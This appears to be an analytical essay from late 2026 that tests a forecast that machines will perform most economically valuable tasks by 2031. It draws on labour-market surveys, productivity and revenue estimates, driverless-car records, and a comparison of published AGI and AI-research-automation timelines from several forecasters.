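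A poll in July 2026 gave more direct evidence of how much work AI does. In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), 20 per cent of 1,106 employed adults said AI now handled at least one task that they used to pass to a coworker or contractor. Allwork.Space's *Half of U.S. Adults Used AI Last Week* (2026) describes an earlier poll by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos. In that poll, about 20 per cent of full-time workers said AI had taken over parts of their job, and 15 per cent said it had let them take on new kinds of work.

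A fifth of workers say AI does "parts" of their job, but that amounts to much less than a fifth of all work. The workers Bick and colleagues surveyed did 4.7 of the listed tasks on average, so if AI had completely taken over one task for each of that fifth and none for anyone else, it would have taken over about 4 per cent of tasks. Most of that fifth have probably lost less than a whole task. Together with the 2.2 per cent of hours saved, this suggests that generative AI has replaced between 2 and 4 per cent of human work in the American economy.

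Company revenue is another rough measure of how much work AI does. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) by July 2026. Anthropic alone was earning about $65 billion a year by September. American wages, by comparison, total about $10.3 trillion, based on an MIT-led estimate that $1.2 trillion is 11.7 per cent of the wage bill, reported in Space Daily's *A 2025 MIT-led study mapped 32,000 skills across 923 occupations* (2026).

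The two companies' revenue therefore equals about 1 per cent of American wages. If AI did work for a tenth of what people charge, $100 billion would buy work worth 10 per cent of those wages. But the true share must be well below that, because the companies have customers worldwide, many people pay for private use, and some of the money goes on failed drafts or work nobody would have paid a person to do.

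### The missing white-collar jobs

If AI were replacing many workers, the effect should eventually appear in employment data. A study published in November by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, with RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend predicts (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the study names AI as a possible cause. RAISE US is a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. Its partners include Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

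Researchers calculate a gap like this by extending past job growth and subtracting the actual number of jobs, so the result depends heavily on which growth rate they extend. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, had earlier estimated a gap twice as large. Employment in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services grew by 1.9 per cent a year from 2015 to 2019, and Levanon extended that rate through 2026. The result was a shortfall of about 3 million jobs, or 8 per cent, which implies about 34.5 million actual jobs. If the trend had been 1.4 per cent a year over seven years, the gap would shrink to about 1.7 million.

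There are good reasons to expect slower growth even without AI. In slides for the *2026 Colloquium on Global Competitiveness*, Levanon (2026) notes that the working-age population has stopped growing and that immigration policy has had a major effect on the labour market. In *Rough time for office workers* (2026), the Burning Glass Institute also blames companies' efforts to correct pandemic overhiring and streamline operations.

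The timing also suggests that AI did not start the decline, though it may be helping to prolong it. Employment in these sectors peaked in November 2022, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), and OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month.

AI probably explains some of the gap today but is unlikely to explain all of it. The shortfall of 1.5 million is about 4 per cent of 35 million jobs. AI saves 2.2 per cent of hours across the economy and probably more in offices, so the saving could be large enough to account for the gap if it is twice as high in white-collar work. But firms would also have to use all the saved time to hire fewer people, and many surely use it to produce more or to let staff finish earlier.

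Comparing occupations that use AI heavily with those that don't avoids the problem of choosing a trend. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, made this comparison for 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It measured how employment and pay changed after 2023 in the heavy-use group and subtracted the change in the other group. It found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth in the heavy-use occupations fell by 6.7 per cent.

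This is weaker evidence of no effect than it looks. Edlich and Slok identified the heavy users from logs of conversations with Claude. Bick and colleagues, who cite their paper among several that use such logs, argue that the method is likely to be inaccurate because the software that sorts the conversations has no data on the user's occupation. For example, it classes over 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations as editing documents, a task that belongs to occupations with only 2.4 per cent of workers. Putting occupations in the wrong group would hide a real effect. Edlich and Slok also found the greatest harm to wages among low-paid service workers, who are among the least likely to use AI, which suggests that their method may be measuring something other than AI's effect.

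Employers reported little change in a New York Fed survey from August 2025, which TechInformed's *Is AI actually replacing workers, or just changing what they do?* summarises. Among service firms that used AI, 1 per cent had laid people off because of it in the previous six months, another 12 per cent had hired fewer people and 11 per cent had hired more. That fits the Burning Glass finding that any job losses come through reduced hiring, but nearly as many of these firms increased hiring as reduced it.

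There is weak evidence of a larger effect in the output data. The same white-collar sectors produce more than 40 per cent of American GDP with 20 per cent of the country's workers, and Axios reports that their output kept growing while their employment fell. Levanon attributes most of a recent surge in productivity to these sectors, and part of the surge to AI. However, a company that overhired in 2021 and then gradually let its headcount fall would also produce more per worker.

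AI's contribution is still too small to detect in the national figures. The share of work hours saved by AI rose by 0.6 percentage points in about 18 months, which would add roughly 0.4 points a year to productivity growth if workers put all that time to use. Productivity growth often varies by more than that from year to year for unrelated reasons. Todd, who thinks most people have underestimated AI's progress, agrees that AI has not yet had a large effect on GDP or employment.

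### Storm forecasts and driverless cars

Machines may already be better and cheaper than people at a few tasks, and in regular use for them. Predicting hurricane tracks is one of the clearest cases. The meteorologist Michael Lowry, in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), found that up to 6 September Google DeepMind's model had predicted the tracks of the 2026 season's storms better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. The margin reached 30 per cent at five days ahead. The model and the official forecasts were about equally accurate in predicting the storms' strength.

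The Center's forecasters use DeepMind's model as one of their best tools and could see its predictions before issuing their own, so their adjustments seem to have made track forecasts less accurate on average. One partial season is a short test, and forecasters could not have known in advance how well the model would do. People still issue the warnings, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Issuing a warning also involves deciding how much risk a coastal town should accept, and someone has to be accountable for that decision. Predicting the track would count towards Dalrymple's forecast even though the forecaster's job would remain.

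Driverless taxis are the best example of AI doing physical work. Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The analysis is the company's own, but injury crashes are common enough over that distance that so large a difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

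Half a million rides a week is still a small amount of work. If a full-time driver can complete 100 rides a week, Waymo's fleet does the work of about 5,000 drivers, in a country where several million people drive for a living. The ride numbers also don't show whether a ride costs Waymo less than it would cost a company with human drivers, after paying for the cars and support staff.

In November 2026, several of Waymo's cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety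 Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

Every car in a driverless taxi fleet runs much the same software, so a fault in one is a reason to stop them all, whereas a human taxi driver who makes the same mistake loses only their own licence. A regulator can therefore take many driverless taxis off the road in a day, even when they are safer on average than human drivers.

Waymo's record is of little use for judging robots that could do many kinds of physical work, because its cars do a single task on roads that people built to be predictable. A general-purpose robot in a care home or on a building site would have to handle objects and rooms it had never seen, and no such robot has a safety record nearly as long as Waymo's. Cost also holds back robots of all kinds, as Anthropic's estimates showed.

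### Why adoption lags behind capability

The MIT-led study estimated that AI's skills overlap with 11.7 per cent of the wage bill, several times the share of hours that AI saves. An overlap in skills doesn't prove that AI can do the work well, but the gap suggests that employers aren't using all of its abilities. In a May 2026 survey of firms in the central United States, reported in the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption*, 34 per cent said that only a small share of their employees used AI tools regularly, and most firms described themselves as being in the early stages of adoption.

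Bick and colleagues looked for jobs where people use AI much less than its abilities would predict. Based on an earlier measure of how much AI could speed up each job, 61 per cent of medical secretaries would be expected to use it, but only 17 per cent do. Among workers who check documents for accuracy or compliance, only 8 per cent use AI for that work, against a predicted 28 per cent. These workers handle private records, and a mistake can have legal consequences. Better models alone will not remove these obstacles. A hospital also needs a system that keeps records confidential and a rule about who is liable when the AI is wrong. Some of the survey's odder results, such as heavy AI use among operators of construction equipment, may be noise, because an occupation needed only 20 respondents to be included.

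Habit and experience matter too. The task a person was doing explained only 11 per cent of the variation in whether they used AI for it, but adding who the person was raised this to 44 per cent. Age, education and sex accounted for little of the difference between people. Bick and colleagues think that people make an effort once to learn what AI is good for, and then use it more widely. They estimate that when a worker's use of AI on other tasks rises by ten percentage points, the chance of using it on any given task rises by five to seven points. If they are right, adoption will keep growing for some time even if the models stop improving.

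Job numbers don't always show how much work machines have taken over. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson compare two American occupations whose routine tasks computers automated over about four decades. The number of accounting clerks fell by 32 per cent while their wages rose by 39 per cent, whereas the number of inventory clerks rose by 175 per cent while their wages fell by 13 per cent.

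Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks computers automated. Accounting software removed the simple filing and arithmetic, leaving harder problems that fewer people could solve. Scanners and stock systems removed the inventory clerk's most skilled work, such as tracking and pricing, and left counting and shelving, which almost anyone could do. They found that across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018, wages rose about 18 per cent when the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, and fell when it declined.

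Dalrymple's forecast could therefore come true without mass unemployment. Inventory clerks lost much of their original work to machines, yet their numbers nearly tripled. So even if AI accounted for all 1.5 million missing jobs, that number would be a poor measure of how many tasks AI has taken over.

### How adoption could jump

Employers can give AI several consecutive tasks at a time. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2025), in *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work*, model a job as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also do several steps in a row, using each result in the next step, while a person checks only the final output. This arrangement, which Demirer and colleagues call a chain, saves money by removing the checks in between, but an error at any step spoils the result.

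Suppose a report takes three steps: collecting figures, choosing which ones matter, and writing them up. Collecting and writing cost £30 each by hand, and choosing costs £10. Each time AI attempts a step, a person spends £6 worth of time giving instructions and checking the result, and starts again if it fails. AI succeeds 95 per cent of the time at collecting and writing, but half the time at choosing.

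Considered alone, the choosing step is cheaper for a person to do, at £10, because AI would need two attempts on average, at a total of £12. If a person does the choosing and AI does the other two steps at £6.32 each (£6 divided by 0.95), the report costs about £22.60. But if AI does all three steps in a chain, the chance that everything goes right is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.95, or 45 per cent, and at £6 per attempt the report costs £13.30. The firm therefore saves money by giving AI the choosing step too, even though a person does it better.

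The switch can be sudden. In this example, AI would have to choose the figures successfully 60 per cent of the time to take over that step alone, but only about 29 per cent of the time for the chain to save money. A model that improved from 28 to 30 per cent would seem hardly any better in a trial, yet the firm would stop paying anyone to choose the figures. The firm would save almost nothing at first, because it would spend the money on checking failed reports instead, but every later improvement in the model would cut that cost.

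The chain saves money only if the final check is cheap. If someone has to review the choice of figures to know whether the report is sound, the check might cost £12 instead of £6. The chain would then cost £26.60, and the firm should keep a person on the middle step. Chains should therefore spread first where a bad final result is easy to recognise, as it often is in software.

Demirer and colleagues found some support for the model in data on how people use Claude. The tasks AI did tended to be next to each other in a job's sequence of tasks, and similar steps in different occupations were more likely to be automated where AI also did the neighbouring steps. But they used an AI model to put each job's tasks in order, and their data on AI use came from conversation logs, which Bick and colleagues distrust.

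Chains could lead to machines performing most tasks, as Dalrymple literally forecast, but without the quality he described. In the example, a machine would choose the figures even though a person does it better.

### How fast the automated share would have to grow

The table extends the two survey measures from the second quarter of 2026 to January 2031, a period of about 56 months.

| Measure | Late 2024 | Spring 2026 | Doubling time so far | Share in January 2031 at that rate | Doubling time needed to reach 50% |
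|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours that AI assists | 4.1% | 6.3% | 29 months | 24% | 19 months |
| Hours that AI saves | 1.6% | 2.2% | 39 months | 6% | 12 months |

The observed rates are rough, and because of rounding alone, the doubling time for hours saved could be anywhere from 33 to 47 months. Even 33 months is well over twice the 12 months that the forecast requires. If AI has already taken over 4 per cent of work instead of 2.2 per cent, the required doubling time rises only to about 15 months.

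Early growth would probably have to be faster still. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, with growth slowing as the easiest users and tasks run out. On such a curve, the ratio of automated work to other work grows at a steady rate. Measured by hours saved, that ratio would have to double about every ten months. Physical work makes this harder, because jobs that people could do entirely from home account for less than half of all American wages.

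Slow growth over the next year or two would not rule out the forecast. If the share of hours saved doubled about every 12 months, it would still be only about 8 per cent in May 2028, and most of the change would come in the last two years before the deadline.

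## How the forecast compares with other forecasts

Forecasters who publish dates for advanced AI often mean different events. One may mean AI that writes all of a company's software and another may mean machines that can do every job on earth, but newspapers report both as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The event Dalrymple forecasts falls between these two. In January 2026, his timeline was shorter than those in most independent forecasts of comparable events, but close to that of one well-known forecast The Guardian reported the same week.

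### Putting the milestones in order

Automated coding is the easiest milestone for which forecasters commonly predict a date. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The next milestone is the automation of AI research, which forecasters define in different ways. Cotra uses "parity", the point at which a company would be better off firing all its researchers than going back to the AI of 2020, though people might still be useful after that. The AI Futures Project uses a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning that a company would choose AI alone over a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reserves "full automation" for the point at which firing all the humans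 would slow progress by only about 5 per cent.

The AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected progress in roughly this order: AI would first speed up programming, then take over parts of projects while people set the direction, and finally run whole cycles of research alone.

Machines will probably be able to do AI research before they can do most economically valuable tasks, which is Dalrymple's milestone. This order isn't certain, since a machine could master routine office work before it had good research judgement. But AI companies are working hardest on automating their own research, and success there would speed up everything else.

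The AI Futures Project describes a harder milestone, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which would beat the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could automate all white-collar work. TED-AI would almost certainly satisfy the quality part of Dalrymple's forecast even without better robots, since jobs that can be done entirely from home account for nearly half of American wages. Anyone who expects TED-AI before 2031 should therefore expect his forecast to come true, provided the machines are cheap enough.

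The hardest milestones are machines that can do every task, including physical ones, and machines that can do every occupation. Employers would finish handing all that work over to machines some time after those milestones.

Machines could also do most tasks long before they can do all of them. If they could do half of all tasks in January 2031, and the ratio of tasks they can do to tasks they can't then doubled every two years, they would reach 90 per cent in 2037, 99 per cent in 2044 and 99.9 per cent near the end of 2050. Someone could therefore agree with Dalrymple and still expect that machines won't be able to do the last few tasks for decades.

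### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has several times surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences. In 2023 it asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is close to Dalrymple's wording but with "every" in place of "most". It told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore tasks such as jury service, where being human is an advantage.

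Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The others gave the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each of the 1,714 answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2047, which was 13 years earlier than the 50 per cent date in the 2022 survey.

When AI Impacts asked about occupations instead of tasks, the date for a 50 per cent chance moved back 69 years, to about 2116. This makes little sense, since a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the gap to framing and warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. It says the earlier date refers to "most human professions", but AI Impacts had asked about every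 task, so the two questions were closer in meaning than that description suggests. Perhaps people picture a surgeon or a priest when asked about an "occupation", and something smaller when asked about a "task".

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the two sets of answers and recommends reporting a range, with a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. On that reading, researchers in 2023 thought full automation by 2031 very unlikely. They didn't give a date for the automation of most tasks, which could come earlier than the automation of all tasks.

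AI Impacts ran another survey of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024 and published it in 2026. Todd reports that their median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

An error of 28 years is a good reason to distrust the survey's other dates, but not to make them all 28 years earlier. Mathematics suits current training methods unusually well, so the researchers' predicted date for proofs could have been far too late even if their date for nursing is roughly right.

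### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces LEAP, a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists every month and compares their answers with those of the general public.

One of its early results spread in a misleading form. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the average expert saw only a 23 per cent chance that AI in 2030 would resemble a "rapid" scenario, which matches some of the claims company leaders make. But the institute had asked what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030 as the closest description of the world. According to a correction quoted on the forum page *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panellists will choose it. An expert who felt sure that progress would be moderate might still expect a fifth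 of the panel to call it rapid. The 23 per cent is therefore not a probability that can be compared with Dalrymple's forecast.

The panel's experts expected generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the public expected 10 per cent. If the survey trend since late 2024 continues, the share will reach about 24 per cent by January 2031, so even the experts may have been a little cautious. But all three figures are far below half, and they count hours AI assists with, not work it takes over. The median expert also expected white-collar employment to grow by 2 per cent by 2030. If the panel is right, Dalrymple's forecast will be wrong on the literal reading, that employers will have handed most tasks to machines.

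The panel expected much faster growth for driverless cars. The median expert thought they would provide 20 per cent of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27 per cent in late 2024. That is a 74-fold increase, or a doubling about every 12 months for six years. The share of working hours that AI saves would need to double at the same rate from spring 2026 to reach half by January 2031. The experts evidently think such growth is possible for a single product that already works, but don't expect it across the whole economy.

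### What company leaders expect

According to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted by April 2025 that AGI would arrive within five years. Dalrymple's five-year period ends about nine months after theirs, so his forecast was close to what the heads of the leading companies expected. They also have a commercial interest in the prediction.

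Anthropic made the most specific forecast when it told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines the term using an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Powerful AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could do whatever a person can do through a computer, and could work alone on assignments that take people days or weeks. This definition doesn't require a body, but it sets a higher standard for computer work than Dalrymple's forecast does.

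Greenblatt gave Anthropic credit for making a prediction at all, but wished it were more precise and thought it unlikely to come true. With a few months left, he looks right. METR thought in November that even Claude Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research. But according to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that month that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Companies can be sued for misleading statements in such filings, so this claim carries more weight than a remark in an interview.

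### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The forecasts that have attracted the most attention come from the AI Futures Project, a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI companies automate their own research and soon build AI far beyond human ability. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, says that in the story machines have automated most of the economy by about 2029, which would fulfil Dalrymple's forecast more than a year early.

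AI 2027 has AGI arriving in 2027 because it considers that the most likely single year, but it does not consider AGI likely to arrive by then. If someone gives 20 per cent to 2027, 15 per cent to 2028 and smaller amounts to many later years, 2027 is the most likely year even though later dates have a combined chance of nearly 80 per cent. The median, the date by which the forecaster sees an even chance of arrival, is the better summary. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was 2031.

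Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts both moved later over the rest of that year. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median as the end of 2029 in August and December 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's reached January 2035. The reasons included that events seemed to be moving more slowly than in the AI 2027 scenario, that the group had corrected its mathematical model, and that there was evidence AI tools sometimes slowed programmers down.

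On 6 January 2026, two days after its interview with Dalrymple, The Guardian reported that Kokotajlo, a "leading AI expert", had delayed his timeline. The AI Futures Project objected that the newspaper had compared the old most likely year with a new median, which exaggerated the change. It also objected that the newspaper had presented settings based on Lifland's views as Kokotajlo's.

Kokotajlo's new median for AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive work was in the last month of Dalrymple's five years, so he was giving about even odds to a harder milestone by almost the same date. A reader who saw both articles that week could easily have missed this and thought that Dalrymple was speeding up while Kokotajlo was backing down.

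The group's estimates then moved earlier again. By April, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the story's pace, and in July they raised this to about 75 per cent.

The largest change came on 10 November, five days after METR published its finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, a condition Dalrymple didn't attach to his.

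They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line gave the second half of 2027. Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of how much faster AI makes them gave mid-2028. The dates agree fairly well, but the methods all rely on data from one company.

The earliest date, a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, came from filtering the group's own model. The model produces thousands of possible futures, and the group kept only those in which AI had sped up progress 1.7 times by November 2026, a figure based on its reading of METR's report. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, a speed-up that large had less than a 4 per cent chance. The filter therefore kept a small set of unusually fast futures, which unsurprisingly continue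 quickly. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later.

When a result is so unlikely under a model, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. METR said a total speed-up of only 1.3 times would not surprise it. If AI caused 80 per cent of that increase, its contribution would be about 1.24 times, close to the figure the group used for May. That would leave little reason for such a large change of view. Anthropic's redactions prevent the public from checking which is right. Lifland and colleagues said they had published in a hurry and might have made errors, although they doubted that any would overturn their main conclusion.

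Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the group's direction is right but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. He suspects some people are now overreacting after ignoring what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. But he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody had built something close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028.

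### Greenblatt's and Cotra's estimates

Greenblatt changed his mind earlier in the year and for different reasons. In August 2025, he judged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) that progress was only somewhat faster than in the past, with no very large jumps. By spring 2026 he had raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 per cent to just under 30 per cent.

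He gives his reasons in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). Two generations of models in a row had beaten his expectations. He had also built a system that let AI agents work on very large programming projects, and they completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work, though the code was low quality. The agents did well because they could write their own tests and keep trying until the software passed, so mistakes did little harm.

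For the same reason, we can infer less about work that tests cannot check. Greenblatt found that the agents had poor judgement wherever a test could not correct them. They chose bad priorities and often rated weak results as good. He believes agents' judgement is improving much more slowly than their general ability to get things done, perhaps because judgement depends on the first stage of training, in which models learn from huge amounts of text.

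Dalrymple assumed that the length of task AI could finish was only two or three times shorter on AI companies' ordinary internal work than on METR's tests. That now looks doubtful, because the figures OpenAI published in November imply a gap of about twentyfold at a 50 per cent success rate. Taken alone, this should make him more cautious, although METR's report on Anthropic suggests the opposite.

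Greenblatt's median for parity in AI research is early 2031, and his median for TED-AI is about three and a half years later. The gap between the medians exaggerates the expected wait, because each stage has some chance of taking a very long time and those chances add up. If research parity arrives before 2035, he expects TED-AI about a year and three-quarters later.

His most demanding milestone adds physical industry, requiring AI to be worth more than people in everything needed to keep AI running, including mining, construction and manufacturing, and also in winning wars. His median is late 2034. Cotra's median for a similar milestone without the military part was mid-2032, and her median for parity in AI research was early 2030. Both gave these dates before METR's report. In November Cotra wrote that the report pointed to much shorter timelines than most researchers outside the companies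 had projected.

### What divides Erdil and Kokotajlo

On 27 November the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel reports that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, in 2027.

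Much of that gap comes from the difference between the two milestones. When Patel asked both how likely it was that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029, Erdil said around 20 per cent and Kokotajlo said more than 50. Kokotajlo was also more hesitant than the headline suggests, saying it was "slightly more likely than not" that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027. Patel said the two agreed on more than he had expected.

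Erdil traces the disagreement mainly to an assumption called the software-only singularity. Even if companies stopped adding computers, AI researchers could still find ways to get more out of the ones they had, and the improved AI would find further improvements. Kokotajlo thinks this loop would probably run for a long time, compressing perhaps ten years of progress into months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give that more than a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years. He thinks AI will also need more computing power and more real-world data, which take time to acquire.

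Forecasters have estimated the probability of a milder version of this question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study of whether six years of AI progress would occur within two years at some point in the next few years. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20 per cent, and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, gave 8 per cent. Estimates rose to 18 per cent when the forecasters imagined AI that beat human researchers on month-long projects. METR's estimate for Anthropic, a doubling of pace, is much of the way to the threefold speed-up in the question, though it covers only one company.

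Kokotajlo also expects current weaknesses, such as the huge amount of data a model needs to learn something new, to disappear quickly once AI does the research. This depends on how fast AI's research judgement improves, and his colleague Lifland also disagrees with him about that. In an explanation from the AI Futures Project, Lifland calls this by far the biggest cause of their differences over how fast AI would advance once it could do the research. Changing only this setting in Kokotajlo's model to Lifland's value lengthens the time from automated coding to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

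An uncertainty of nine months in that interval hardly matters for Dalrymple's forecast. If companies automate AI research by 2028 and the loop works even roughly as Kokotajlo expects, machines will have the necessary abilities before 2031 on either man's setting. If Erdil is right, progress will depend on how quickly AI improves at ordinary work, including physical work. He is not pessimistic about that, and expects that by the end of 2027 AI will control robots that do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

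### The forecasts side by side

The table runs roughly from the easiest milestone to the hardest. A year alone is a median.

| Milestone | Forecaster | Date made | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coding | Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| Parity in AI research | Cotra | By spring 2026 | Early 2030 |
| Parity in AI research | Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | Early 2031 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Probably in 2027 |
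| Superhuman AI researcher | Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Full automation of AI research | Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | Just under 30% by end of 2028 |
| Most economically valuable tasks | Dalrymple | January 2026 | Within five years, no probability given |
| "Powerful AI" | Anthropic | March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| TED-AI | Kokotajlo | January 2026 | December 2030 |
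| TED-AI | Lifland | January 2026 | January 2035 |
| TED-AI | Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | About mid-2034 |
| TED-AI | AI Futures Project | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| AI more competent than any expert | Erdil | November 2026 | About 20% before 2029 |
| AI production parity | Cotra | By spring 2026 | Mid-2032 |
| Full automation | Erdil | November 2026 | 2040 |
| Every task | AI researchers | 2023 | 2047 |
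| Every occupation | AI researchers | 2023 | About 2116 |

In January 2026, Dalrymple's date was about four years earlier than Lifland's median for TED-AI, and Greenblatt's forecast a few months later was similarly late. But both of those forecasts were for AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive work, and AI should be able to do most tasks sooner than that. Mertens and colleagues' projection for written tasks suggests the same. At the time, a careful independent forecaster could have called Dalrymple's outcome plausible without calling it likely. Since November, his forecast has looked late compared with the AI Futures Project's dates, though still early compared with Erdil's.

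Several people in this table work on AI safety, read one another's posts and comment on one another's drafts, so their forecasts are not independent, and one persuasive report can shift them all at once. People who think advanced AI is a century away also have little reason to publish dates for it, so the table may underrepresent them.

### How well earlier forecasts have done

In October 2026, Todd, who writes about AI forecasting and sits on the LEAP panel, reviewed the previous 18 months of predictions. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The leaders' claims about the next six months would have been fairly accurate as claims about the next six to 18 months.

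| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
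| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Share of work that AI assists, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

Todd's own forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's but still far too low. He expected AI to reach 97 per cent on FrontierMath in 2030, and it came close to that score more than three years early. He also gave only a 7 per cent chance that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize by December 2027.

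He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he and others often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When a score is low, going from 2 to 4 per cent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20, so a score that is rising slowly may soon rise much faster.

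Todd's conclusion is probably right for the abilities that benchmarks measure, but his method exaggerates it. In October, he scored forecasts for the end of 2026. A forecast that AI had already reached was too low, but one it hadn't reached could still prove correct by the end of December. Early scoring therefore finds more underestimates than overestimates. That can't explain misses as large as those on mathematics. It also can't explain the result for the share of work that AI assists, because the deadline for that forecast had already passed.

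The forecasts have also erred in both directions. Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. He also says *AI 2027* was too fast overall, with events moving at 70 to 90 per cent of its pace. In March, Cotra replaced her forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year with a guess of more than 100 hours. METR's November figure of about a working week lies between the two. It is at about the 80th percentile of her original forecast, which was 40 hours, so that forecast may turn out to be no worse than the revised one.

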